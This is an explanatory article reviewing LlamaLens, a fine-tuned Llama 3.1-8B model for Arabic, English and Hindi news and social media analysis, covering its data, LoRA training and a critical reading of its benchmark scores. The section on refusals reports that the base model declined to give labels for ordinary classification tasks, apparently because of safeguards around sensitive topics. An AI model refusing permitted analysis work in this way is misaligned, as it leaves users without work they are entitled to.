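# LlamaLens: a specialized language model for news and social media by Firoj Alam and colleagues

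## How LlamaLens was built

LlamaLens is a language model for analyzing news articles and social media posts in Arabic, English and Hindi. It takes a text and an instruction and returns a short answer, usually a label such as "offensive" but in one task a summary. It has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it can run on a single good graphics processor. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues first described it in October 2024 in *LlamaLens*, which came out the following April in a companion volume of NAACL 2025, a conference on computational linguistics.

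Mohamed Bayan Kmainasi, of Qatar University, worked on the model as an intern at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University. Firoj Alam, the last author (usually the senior one in this field), works at QCRI, as do Ali Ezzat Shahroor and Maram Hasanain. The other two authors are from UPES in India and the University of Maryland. The team built the model for journalists, fact-checkers, communication specialists and people who analyze social media.

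Alam and colleagues begin their case for a specialized model, one trained further on data from a single domain or set of tasks, with an analogy from a 2023 survey by Chen Ling and colleagues. People need years of training to become experts, so a model for professional use should get training in its domain too. The analogy proves little by itself, and the gap that Alam and colleagues point to in earlier work is more persuasive. Newsroom tools mostly helped to produce news, often by passing queries to ChatGPT, and existing specialized models did narrower jobs such as detecting claims. The team knew of no earlier model that combined many kinds of news and social media analysis with several languages.

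The group chose Arabic, English and Hindi because of where they work. Kmainasi and colleagues explain that in the Gulf Cooperation Council states, Arabic is the main language, English serves as a common language, and a large Indian expatriate population speaks Hindi. The group started from Meta's Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists eight supported languages, including English and Hindi but not Arabic. Meta had trained the underlying model on more languages than these eight but had not optimized it for the others.

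### Tasks and data

The 18 tasks use 52 datasets, 13 of which deal with fact-checking in a broad sense. Claim detection is identifying whether a text contains a verifiable statement. Check-worthiness is whether a claim is important enough to fact-check, and factuality is whether it is true. The group also covers propaganda, which is communication designed to move people's opinions or actions toward a particular goal, often by rhetorical or psychological techniques. The remaining topics are the credibility of news and "attentionworthiness", which is whether a post needs policymakers' attention.

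Fourteen datasets cover harmful content: offensive language, cyberbullying, a general "harmful" category, and hate speech (language that expresses hostility toward a group or degrades its members). Another thirteen cover opinion and tone: sentiment, emotion, sarcasm, subjectivity and stance (the position an author takes toward a subject). The remaining twelve are mostly for classifying and summarizing news. News genre here includes both an article's topic and its type, such as opinion, reporting or satire. Summarization is covered in all three languages, but natural language inference (judging whether one sentence supports another) is covered only in Hindi.

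For factuality tasks, LlamaLens receives the claim and an instruction, with no search results or other evidence. Its verdict can rest only on the claim's wording and what it learned from its training data, which is a weak basis for checking very recent news.

Alam and colleagues began with 103 public datasets. They excluded some that were different versions of the same data. For example, they kept only the second version of an Arabic sarcasm dataset. The final 52 datasets, 27 in Arabic, 17 in English and 8 in Hindi, contain about 2.7 million samples and 234 labels. Some of the Hindi data is "Hinglish", a mix of Hindi and English. Alam and Hasanain had helped create several of the Arabic datasets, including those for propaganda and subjectivity, so the model partly learned their group's definitions of these tasks.

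To clean the data, Alam and colleagues removed duplicates, dropped entries with fewer than three letters and made the spelling of labels uniform. They also needed each dataset divided into a training set, a development set for checking progress and a test set for the final score. Eighteen datasets came undivided, so they split these 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for development. If a dataset had only training and test sets, they moved 30% of the training set into a development set. They drew these samples so that each set kept the original mix of labels.

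The datasets varied widely in size. The English news genre dataset had 302 training examples, while the English summarization dataset had 306,493. Two English datasets, for summarization and emotion, made up about 30% of the 1.96 million training examples. The authors therefore capped every dataset at 20,000 training examples, again preserving the mix of labels, and this left 0.6 million examples. Applying the cap to their published dataset sizes gives a little over a quarter of a million examples each in Arabic and English and just under 60,000 in Hindi. They describe the threshold as pragmatic and report no experiments with other values.

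### From a labeled post to a training example

Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair a written instruction and an input with the correct answer. Labeled datasets contain texts and answers but no instructions, so Alam and colleagues had two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. They gave each model the dataset's name and language, the task and its definition, and the possible labels, and asked for ten diverse, concise instructions, which made 20 per dataset. A script then picked one of the 20 at random for each training example.

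The instructions were worded in many ways because a model trained on one fixed phrase may learn to respond only to that phrase. Earlier studies had found that varied instructions help a model generalize, but writing hundreds by hand would have been slow and probably monotonous. Ten per model was a compromise, and Kmainasi and colleagues say that finding the best number needs further study. They repeated the procedure to get instructions in Arabic and Hindi, which they used to train a second, "native" version of LlamaLens.

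One of the English datasets in LlamaLens appears to come from *offensive language dataset*, a collection of 36,528 texts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, since the LlamaLens copy has only six fewer texts. One row in the Hugging Face collection contains a placeholder for a username followed by "You are so dope man" and is labeled OFFENSIVE.

1. In the LlamaLens version of this dataset the two possible labels are "offensive" and "not-offensive-hateful", so the row's answer becomes "offensive".
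2. The script draws an instruction. It might be GPT-4o's "Classify the given text as either 'offensive' or 'not-offensive-hateful'."
3. Every instruction ends with a fixed request for the label alone, without explanation, which makes answers easier to score.
4. The script joins the pieces into one string, in a format that QCRI shows on its page for the Arabic data. A standing message comes first and casts the model as a social media expert. The instruction and the post follow, and the expected answer, "offensive", comes last.

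Training then adjusts the model so that this answer becomes more probable whenever it meets a similar request.

The label is almost certainly wrong, because "dope" is praise here, and none of the cleaning steps would catch the error. The sample entry on QCRI's Arabic page has a similar problem. It reports that Syrian air defenses were countering a missile attack on an air base in Homs, and it is labeled "not_claim", although a fact-checker could verify such a statement. Errors like these affect scores as well as training, because the test portions come from the same datasets and a model gains points by reproducing the labelers' mistakes.

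### Training with LoRA

Alam and colleagues started from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They did not use the 70-billion-parameter version because of its cost and because many researchers could not run it. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory even at 8 billion parameters, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced this method in *LoRA* (2021).

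Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Call one of them $W$. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the new matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how strongly the addition counts. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $A$ squeezes a list of 4,096 numbers down to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands those back to 4,096. The correction therefore has to pass through a narrow channel, and $r$ is the width of that channel.

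Full training of this matrix would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. At rank 128, $A$ and $B$ each hold 4,096 × 128 numbers. Together that is about 1.05 million, one sixteenth as many. At rank 16, the total would be about 131,000.

Training begins from the unchanged base model. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, describes the usual setup, in which $A$ starts with small random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero at first. After training, one can add the product to $W$ and discard $A$ and $B$, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

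Rank 128 is relatively high. Hu and colleagues had matched the quality of full training on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, while cutting the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Alam and colleagues chose a higher rank because a 2024 study by Chunlei Xin and colleagues had found that larger ranks help when one model must learn many tasks. They set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, so the fraction in the formula is 1. They trained the final model on the 0.6 million examples for two epochs (full passes through the data), at 16-bit precision, on four Nvidia H100 processors, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 16.

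Before that run, Alam and colleagues chose the order of the training data by training four models with QLoRA, which uses less memory. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model whose weights are stored in 4 bits each. Eight billion weights need about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so QLoRA rounds each weight to the nearest available level. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, in *QLoRA* (2023), spaced the levels so that each should receive an equal share of the weights. Since most weights are close to zero, the levels are closer together there, which reduces the rounding error. Recovering approximate weights from the 4-bit codes also requires scaling constants, which QLoRA compresses too.

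The rounded weights stay fixed during training, and only $A$ and $B$ change. The calculations run at 16 bits. Alam and colleagues kept the rank at 16 in these trial runs, so the trial models differed from the final one in both rank and precision.

### Turning answers into scores

Alam and colleagues tested their models zero-shot, giving an instruction but no solved examples in the prompt. They used the first instruction written for each dataset and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Because a model may write more than the label, a script searched each reply for the label, converted it to lowercase and replaced stray non-Latin letters with Latin ones.

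Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can flatter a model when one label is much more common than the others. F1 is more demanding. It combines precision (of the posts the model flagged, how many deserved it) with recall (of the posts that deserved flagging, how many it found) as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

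Suppose 20 of 100 posts are offensive. A model flags 15 posts, 10 of them correctly, and misses the other 10 offensive ones. Its precision on the offensive class is 10/15 and its recall is 10/20, which gives an F1 of 0.57. It gets 75 of the 80 inoffensive posts right, and its F1 on that class is 0.91. Different ways of combining these two F1 scores give quite different impressions of the same model.

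| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the positive class | offensive posts only | 0.57 |
| Macro F1 | plain average of 0.57 and 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Weighted F1 | average weighted by class size, 20 to 80 | 0.84 |
| Micro F1 | counts pooled over both classes | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 85 right out of 100 | 0.85 |

For each dataset, Kmainasi and colleagues used the measure reported with the highest published score they could find. This makes sense for individual datasets, but an average over all 52 mixes different measures and is hard to interpret. For example, if 80% of the posts in a dataset are inoffensive, a model that labels every post inoffensive would have an accuracy of 0.80 but an F1 of zero on the offensive class.

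Summaries need a different measure, ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighboring words that a summary shares with a reference summary written in advance. If the reference is "police close the bridge after flood" and the model writes "police close the road", the two share "police close" and "close the". That is two of the model's three pairs and two of the reference's five, and the score is the harmonic mean of those shares, 0.5. The best published scores on these news datasets are only about 0.14 to 0.15, because a good summary can use different words from the reference.

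### Release and license

As of May 2026, QCRI's *LlamaLens* collection on Hugging Face offered two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained with English instructions and the other with native-language ones. It also held five datasets, three with English instructions and two with Arabic or Hindi ones. The three English-instruction datasets contain the full 2.7 million samples, far more than the 0.6 million used for training. The paper had named smaller models for users with limited hardware as a goal, but the collection listed no 4-bit version. The weight files that QCRI first uploaded total about 32 gigabytes, or four bytes per parameter. That is twice what 16-bit storage requires, so a newsroom with modest equipment would have to compress the model itself.

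The models and data carry a Creative Commons license, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, run and modify them for noncommercial purposes if they credit the authors and release any adapted version on the same terms. A university or a nonprofit fact-checking group can retrain LlamaLens on its own posts. A social media company would need separate permission to build it into a commercial moderation service, even though the authors hope the model will be "invaluable to news agencies, journalists, and social media platforms".

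## How it scored against its base model and earlier results

LlamaLens scored higher than its base model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, on 47 of the 52 datasets. Kmainasi and colleagues also compared it with the highest earlier published score they could find for each dataset. They found none for four datasets and left those four out of their averages.

| Language | Base model | LlamaLens | Published best |
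|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.540 | 0.735 | 0.773 |
| English | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.773 |
| Hindi | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.613 |

The LlamaLens column is for the version trained with English instructions. This version scored about 0.2 higher than the base model in every language. It scored slightly below the published results in Arabic and English, and above them in Hindi.

### Gains over the base model

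The team reports an average improvement of 62% over the base model, although the averages themselves rose by only 36% in Arabic, 41% in English and 38% in Hindi. The larger number comes from working out a percentage gain for each dataset and then averaging the percentages:

$$\text{average gain} = \frac{1}{52}\sum_{i=1}^{52}\frac{s_i - b_i}{b_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is LlamaLens's score on dataset $i$ and $b_i$ is the base model's. With the published scores, this formula gives just under 63%. Its results for each language are within a percentage point of the team's reported gains of 59%, 71% and 56%.

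Dividing by $b_i$ gives the most influence to datasets where the base model did badly. English cyberbullying went from 0.175 to 0.836, which counts as a gain of 378%. Arabic summarization counts as a gain of 279%, although its score only went from 0.034 to 0.129. These two datasets and AraFacts, an Arabic fact-checking dataset, contribute 18 of the 63 percentage points. The median gain, about 36%, better reflects what training did for a typical dataset.

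Some of the base model's low scores probably have little to do with understanding. On the English cyberbullying dataset, which has six labels, it was right 17.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing (17%). It sometimes declined to answer, and when it did answer, it had no examples of how the annotators distinguished the categories, while LlamaLens had been trained on thousands. Learning those conventions is useful to anyone who wants the same labels, but it is a narrower achievement than getting better at analyzing news. Adding a few solved examples to the base model's prompt would have helped to distinguish these two kinds of improvement, but the team did not test this.

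The results vary a lot even within a single task. Each row below uses its own measure, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Task and dataset | Base model | LlamaLens | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, Arabic (ArPro) | 0.597 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Propaganda, English (QProp) | 0.759 | 0.963 | 0.667 |
| Factuality, Arabic (AraFacts) | 0.210 | 0.771 | 0.850 |
| Factuality, English (News_dataset) | 0.654 | 0.999 | 0.920 |
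| Factuality, English (Politifact) | 0.121 | 0.287 | 0.490 |
| Hate speech, Arabic (annotated-hatetweets-4) | 0.257 | 0.526 | 0.630 |
| Hate speech, Hindi (hate-speech-detection) | 0.750 | 0.963 | 0.639 |
| Check-worthiness, Arabic (CheckThat! 2024) | 0.610 | 0.502 | 0.569 |
| Check-worthiness, English (CheckThat! 2024) | 0.404 | 0.942 | 0.753 |
| News genre, English (SemEval 2023) | 0.687 | 0.241 | 0.815 |
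| Subjectivity, Arabic (ThatiAR) | 0.562 | 0.441 | 0.800 |

The worst failure is on the SemEval news genre dataset, where a model has to tell opinion, reporting and satire apart. The base model got 57 of the only 83 test articles right, and LlamaLens got 20, fewer than the 28 or so that random guessing would get. One possible cause is that LlamaLens learned to identify an article's topic instead. This dataset supplied just 302 training examples, while two other English "news genre" datasets supplied up to 20,000 each, labeled by topic. The team does not discuss the cause.

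Training also made the model worse at Arabic subjectivity and at Hindi natural language inference, where the score fell from 0.633 to 0.568. Both datasets are small, with 2,446 and 1,251 training examples respectively. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the English subjectivity dataset is even smaller, with 825 examples, and the score on it rose from 0.535 to 0.642.

The fifth loss looks like an error. On News_Category, an English dataset with 42 topic labels, the base model has a macro F1 of 0.970. LlamaLens scored 0.824 after training on the dataset, and the published best is 0.769. On a set of CNN articles with only six labels, the same base model had an accuracy of 0.644. A small general model is very unlikely to sort articles into 42 categories almost perfectly without training on them. Kmainasi and colleagues report the 0.970 in three tables without explaining it. If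 the number is too high, it makes LlamaLens look worse than it should in comparison with its base model.

### Comparison with published results

LlamaLens beat the published best result on 23 datasets, came within 0.04 of it on 8 and did worse on 17. It averaged 0.727 overall, against 0.75 for the published results. This is a good result for one model, because the 0.75 comes from dozens of separate systems, many built for a single dataset.

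The published results reflect only the methods that earlier researchers happened to try. The team calls them a "theoretical upper bound", which is wrong because LlamaLens exceeded 23 of them. For emotion in Arabic tweets, the published result came from naive Bayes, a simple statistical method based on word frequencies. For Arabic cyberbullying, it came from a support vector machine, another technique that predates large language models. Several others came from small language models of the BERT family, trained on the dataset in question.

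A few of the best published results came from general models. For Arabic attention-worthiness, GPT-4 scored 0.412 with three solved examples in its prompt, and LlamaLens scored 0.425. For Arabic claim detection, GPT-3.5 scored 0.703 with no examples, and LlamaLens scored 0.734. Both GPT results came from LAraBench, an earlier study that Alam and Hasanain co-wrote. GPT-3.5 was already old when LlamaLens came out. The only general model that Kmainasi and colleagues ran themselves was the base model, so their experiment cannot show whether LlamaLens was better than the strongest general models of its time. They used GPT-4o to write instructions but did not test it.

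The count of 23 wins is also generous, because the team counted any lead as a win but called shortfalls of up to 0.04 comparable. On Arabic cyberbullying, LlamaLens won by 0.007, or about six posts out of 900. Treating leads and shortfalls the same way gives 10 clear wins, 21 near ties and 17 losses, though this is a little harsh on summarization, where scores are so low that a lead of 0.03 is substantial. It is also unclear whether LlamaLens beat the published best on one of the near ties, the Arabic news dataset SANADAlkhaleej. LlamaLens scored 0.984, and the paper lists the published best as 0.968 in one table and 0.986 in another.

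The comparison of averages also depends heavily on two datasets, which account for the whole gap between LlamaLens's 0.727 and the 0.75 for the best published results. Without them, both averages would be 0.743. One is the SemEval dataset, which has 83 test articles. The other is a set of Arabic news headlines with seven emotion labels, where LlamaLens scored 0.480 and the best published score is a perfect 1.000. That score came from a method that only looks at which words a headline contains. People often disagree about the emotion in a headline, so a perfect score from such a crude method more likely reflects a flaw in the earlier test than a standard LlamaLens should have met.

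Kmainasi and colleagues split 18 of the datasets themselves, so the earlier scores on those datasets probably come from different test items, as the team acknowledges. The gap is 0.023 with or without those datasets, although the team reports that leaving them out "reduces the gap", with LlamaLens at 0.693 and the published results at 0.716. The problem still matters for individual results, because nine of the 23 wins are on datasets the team split, including the largest lead, 0.324 on Hindi hate speech.

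### What the test sets measure

Every test set comes from a dataset that LlamaLens also trained on, and the team tested each dataset with the first of the 20 instructions it had used in training. The scores therefore measure how well LlamaLens handles new items from sources it already knows. They are weak evidence of how well it would handle a new task, annotation scheme or set of news outlets, which is what a newsroom would usually have.

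**Propaganda.** The English propaganda dataset, QProp, contains 51,294 articles from 104 news outlets. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues, who created it at QCRI and described it in *Proppy* (2019), gave each article the label of its outlet instead of judging articles individually. Ten of the outlets were propagandistic according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers rate news sources. Such labels are often wrong for individual articles. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) points out that propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective articles to gain credibility, and that respected outlets sometimes publish propaganda.

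The labels also let a model do well by recognizing an outlet's style, because articles from every outlet appear in both the training and test sets of the standard version of QProp. LlamaLens used this version, or one very close to it, since its test set has 10,159 articles and the standard one has 10,162.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had the same concern, so they ran another experiment in which the training and test articles came from different outlets. A classifier that relied on words and short phrases had an F1 of 0.76 on the standard test set but only 0.45 on the new one. Their best classifier for unseen outlets, which relied more on writing style, reached 0.66, compared with a best score of 0.83 on the standard test set. Losing the shortcut explains only part of this drop, because the new training set was also smaller and had only five propagandistic outlets. Still, LlamaLens would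 probably score well below its 0.963 on an outlet it had never seen.

The lead over earlier work on QProp is also much smaller than it appears. The "published best" of 0.667 matches a weak baseline in the *Proppy* paper, a classifier that used only the headlines. The same paper also reports a score of 0.83, but this is the F1 for propagandistic articles alone, whereas LlamaLens's score is a macro F1, which also counts the easier class. If the classifier that scored 0.83 had equal precision and recall, it would have missed about 195 of the 1,141 propagandistic test articles and wrongly flagged as many of the 9,021 others. Its F1 on the others would be about 0.98, and its macro F1 about 0.90. LlamaLens would still be ahead, but by about 0.06 instead of 0.296.

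LlamaLens scored 0.999 on News_dataset, where the task is to classify articles as true or fake. Such a high score should raise suspicion, because the model is given only the article's text. The dataset appears to be a widely used collection that Hadeer Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2017, since Kmainasi and colleagues credit the earlier best result to that group. In that collection, all the true articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

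Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that the word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of this collection's true articles and 0.04% of its fake ones, so a model could get nearly everything right by looking for that one word. Even after Verma deleted the agency's name, the topic tags, and duplicate articles, the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only fell from 0.994 to 0.981. Without the 1,000 words it relied on most, it still reached 0.926. The true and fake articles differ throughout in editorial style, so deleting a short list of clues can't remove the difference.

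Verma also trained DistilBERT, a far smaller language model, and it reached 0.9993, so LlamaLens's near-perfect score is unremarkable on this dataset. When Verma tried the trained classifiers on LIAR, a set of short claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they were barely better than chance at ranking false claims above true ones. LlamaLens was not tested this way, but it also scored much lower on another dataset. On Politifact, which has six degrees of truth, it scored 0.287 even after training on 14,799 examples. That score is probably a fairer measure of how well it can judge a claim from the wording alone.

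Duplicates may have helped too. Verma's copy of the collection has 44,898 articles, and dividing it 70/10/20 would give 31,429 for training, 4,490 for development and 8,980 for testing. The LlamaLens sets have 28,147, 4,376 and 8,616, so the training set is about 10% smaller than expected and the other two only 3 to 4% smaller. One would expect this if the team divided the data first and then removed duplicates within each set, since a larger set contains more complete pairs. In that case, some test articles would still have had an exact copy in the training set. Verma found that 19% of test articles had such a copy when duplicates were not removed before dividing the data. The share for LlamaLens would be lower, because it trained on at most 20,000 of the articles.

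The English and Arabic check-worthiness data comes from CheckThat! 2024, a competition that Alam and Hasanain helped to organize (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation*). LlamaLens scored 0.942 in English, far above the published best of 0.753 from a small trained model called RoBERTa, but the two scores may come from different test items. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) lists 22,501 training items and 317 test items for the English data. The LlamaLens test set has 1,031 items, and its development set has 318, close to the size of the other paper's test set. Kmainasi and colleagues may have swapped the two sets, or tested on data that the organizers had meant for development.

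The LlamaLens team used 500 Arabic test items but does not specify which part of the competition data they came from. The paper's size tables are not entirely reliable either. They list 22,403 training items for both Arabic and English, and the eight development set sizes for Hindi are identical to the first eight in the English table. The sizes are therefore a reason to doubt the English comparison, but they are not conclusive.

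The doubts about test sets affect seven of the ten clear wins. Five of these are on datasets that the team itself divided, including News_dataset, and the other two are on QProp and English check-worthiness. The remaining three wins have none of these problems. LlamaLens scored 0.926 against 0.767 and 0.853 against 0.789 on two Arabic stance datasets, and 0.862 against 0.723 on the Hindi offensive language dataset.

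## What the training comparisons and error analysis show

LlamaLens differs from the systems behind the published scores in size, data and training method, so comparing their scores can't show which of these mattered. Comparing versions of the same model can show the effect of a single factor if nothing else changes. Kmainasi and colleagues trained four 4-bit versions that differed in the order of the training data and two final versions that differed in the language of the instructions. They also read some of the base model's wrong answers.

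### The order of the training data

The four trial models used these orders:

- **Alphabetical:** all the Arabic data, then English, then Hindi, with the datasets in alphabetical order and no shuffling.
- **By language:** the same sequence of languages, with the datasets shuffled inside each one.
- **By task:** one task after another in alphabetical order, with the languages mixed.
- **Fully random:** every example shuffled.

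| Order | Arabic | English | Hindi | All 48 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.589 | 0.627 |
| By language | 0.659 | 0.620 | 0.569 | 0.634 |
| By task | 0.668 | 0.662 | 0.604 | 0.658 |
| Fully random | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.589 | 0.650 |

The last column averages the scores on the 48 datasets with a published best result. Task order had the highest average, and the team used it for the final model.

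To check whether the lead could be luck, Alam and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the models trained in task order and alphabetical order. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two models, then compares the rank totals of each model's wins. The p-value was 0.025, so a result at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in 40 if the models were equally good. But the team picked this pair because the two orders were the best and worst of four. Four orders make six possible pairs, and a strict correction for six comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.15.

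The more useful comparison is with full randomization, the usual default, but the team did not test that difference. Task order scored higher on 30 of the 52 datasets and lower on 21. Applying the same test to the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is no evidence of a real difference. Most of the lead comes from one dataset, English check-worthiness, where task order scored 0.893 and full randomization 0.583. Without that dataset, whose test items may not be the ones the competition's organizers intended, the lead shrinks from 0.008 to 0.001.

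Each order had only one training run, so the Wilcoxon test can show that two particular trained models differ across datasets, but not that two new runs would differ in the same way. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) measured how much this matters by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on two mixes of math and code, using 25 random orders for each mix. At LlamaLens's learning rate, a comparison based on one order per mix ranked the mixes wrongly 43.7% of the time. That percentage does not apply directly to LlamaLens, because the two mixes were nearly equal in quality, the runs were short, and Sweeney measured prediction error instead of task scores. Still, task order and full randomization are also nearly equal, and one run of each is too little to separate them.

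The LlamaLens trials show little sign that training in task order, finishing one task before starting the next, made the model lose what it had learned earlier. Check-worthiness comes near the start of an alphabetical list of tasks, yet task order had the best score of the four on it in both Arabic and English. There was reason to think task order may cause such a loss. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, accuracy on earlier tasks fell once training moved on, by an amount that depended on the sequence.

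The team chose the training order by its average score on the test sets, although every dataset also had a development set meant for such decisions. A test score depends partly on luck with the particular items, so the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck, and a final score on the same items can keep part of that inflation. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reusing test items in this way can overstate gains.

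Choosing the data order on the test set probably had only a small effect on LlamaLens's results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure this kind of effect. In each run they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. For eight language models on a paraphrase task, choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, roughly as much as scores varied from run to run. Kmainasi and colleagues chose among only four orders and then trained a new model, so chance gains in the trial run would not carry over.

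### English or native instructions

The group already had evidence in favor of English prompts. In *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested three models without further training on 11 Arabic datasets. They wrote each prompt entirely in Arabic, entirely in English, or with an Arabic instruction and English labels. Without solved examples, the base model averaged about 0.45 with Arabic prompts, 0.46 with mixed ones and 0.50 with English ones. GPT-4o varied less, from about 0.64 with Arabic prompts to 0.66 with English ones. Even Jais-13b, a model built for Arabic, did best with English prompts, which the group attributes to the large share of English in its training data.

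Alam and colleagues trained a version of LlamaLens on native-language instructions anyway, because users may prefer to write instructions in their own language. The average score was almost the same, at 0.727 with English instructions and 0.723 with native ones, and the two versions scored within 0.05 of each other on 49 of the 52 datasets. On the Arabic datasets, the averages were 0.735 and 0.733. Training seems to have removed most of the base model's disadvantage with Arabic instructions, although the comparison with the earlier study is rough because the datasets differ.

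Even the gap of 0.004 probably has nothing to do with the language of the instructions. It comes from News_Category, where the native version scored 0.520 and the English one 0.824. Without this dataset, the native version would be slightly ahead, at 0.728 to 0.725. Kmainasi and colleagues released native-instruction data only for Arabic and Hindi, so both versions presumably trained on this English dataset with English instructions. If so, the difference of 0.304 also shows how much a single score can vary for other reasons.

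The largest difference in favor of the native version was on Hindi natural language inference, where it scored 0.679 and the English version scored 0.568. The base model scored 0.633, so only the English version did worse than the base model on this dataset. With 447 test items and one run per version, it is hard to tell whether Hindi instructions caused the difference.

The team tested each version with instructions in the language it was trained on, and they report no results for the English version with Arabic or Hindi instructions. A newsroom that writes its prompts in Arabic therefore has better evidence for the native version, even though the averages are the same. Standard Arabic prompts may not be best for every post. In *Are Dialects Better Prompters*, Moudjari and Benamara (2025) tested 12 open models on classifying subjective texts in Arabic dialects, and specialized models with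 dialect prompts did best.

### The 4-bit models

All four trial models beat the base model on average. The best one, which used task order, scored 0.658, compared with 0.527 for the base model and 0.727 for LlamaLens. That is about two thirds of LlamaLens's gain over the base model, with weights that take up a quarter of the memory, which is encouraging for users with modest hardware.

The remaining gap of 0.07 could come from differences in precision, rank or training length. The final model had a rank of 128 instead of 16, and so eight times as many trainable parameters. It may also have trained for longer, but the paper does not give the number of epochs for the trial models. A 4-bit model trained at rank 128 for two epochs would have isolated the effect of precision.

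The heavier training also did not help everywhere. On three of the datasets where LlamaLens did worse than its base model, the trial model with task order did much better than LlamaLens:

| Dataset | Base model | 4-bit, task order | LlamaLens, English | LlamaLens, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News genre, English (SemEval 2023) | 0.687 | 0.470 | 0.241 | 0.253 |
| Check-worthiness, Arabic (CheckThat! 2024) | 0.610 | 0.689 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
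| Subjectivity, Arabic (ThatiAR) | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.441 | 0.383 |

Both final models show the same drops in performance, so bad luck in one run is unlikely to explain them. A higher rank and more training may have let the large datasets overwrite more of what the base model could already do. This would fit the idea that LlamaLens learned to sort news by topic and then did the same with the SemEval articles. The benchmark table alone doesn't show this, because it contains only the final results.

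### Refusals and mixed scripts

Kmainasi and colleagues found that the base model often failed to give a label. It produced phrases such as "I cannot provide a label", or responses claiming that Arabic text was hard to classify without context or a translation. The team attributes this partly to safeguards around sensitive topics. Such safeguards would matter a lot here because the model has to classify hate speech and political claims.

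The base model also mixed scripts within single words. It wrote "factual" with an Arabic letter for the "f" and "sarcastic" with Arabic letters for "sar". In one case it wrote the Korean word for "sports" with an Arabic first letter, although nothing in the instructions involved Korean. The team reports that LlamaLens had neither problem.

Alam and colleagues conclude that training is critical for performance in a given language. Their results would also fit a narrower explanation, that some of the gain came from learning to answer in the required form. Suppose the base model answers 75 of 100 posts, 60 of them correctly, and refuses the other 25. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy is 60%, although it is right 80% of the time when it answers. Training that only stopped the refusals could raise the score to 80% without improving the model's judgment.

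The paper does not measure how much of the gain is of this kind. It neither counts refusals nor explains how the team scored them. The mixed-script words may have had little effect on the scores, because the scoring script already replaced non-Latin letters with Latin ones. *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes the same base model as consistently returning the labels it was asked for. Different prompts and datasets could explain why the two papers differ, but without counts it is impossible to know how common refusals were.

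The format of an answer can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked an untrained model for the same answers in four formats, such as plain text or a field in a structured record. Changing only the format moved accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points across six tasks, and by up to 70 on a set of science questions. Format alone could therefore produce a gain as large as LlamaLens's average of 0.2, though this does not show that it did.

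The 2024 prompting study offers a partial check because it also tested the base model with three solved examples per prompt, chosen for their similarity to the post in question. The study and LlamaLens appear to share three datasets, with the same measures. The study's scores come from samples of 1,000 test items, while LlamaLens was scored on the full test sets.

| Arabic dataset | Mixed prompt, no examples | Mixed prompt, three examples | English prompt, no examples | English prompt, three examples | LlamaLens |
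|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-worthiness | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.425 |
| Claim detection | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.734 |
| Harmful content | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.523 |

With a mixed prompt, three solved examples brought the base model level with LlamaLens on attention-worthiness and closed much of the gap on claim detection. With an English prompt, the examples helped far less and reduced performance on harmful content. The base model could therefore achieve part of LlamaLens's gain without training, but only with the right prompt, and LlamaLens still led clearly on two of the three datasets. Solved examples show both what the labels mean and how to write them, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

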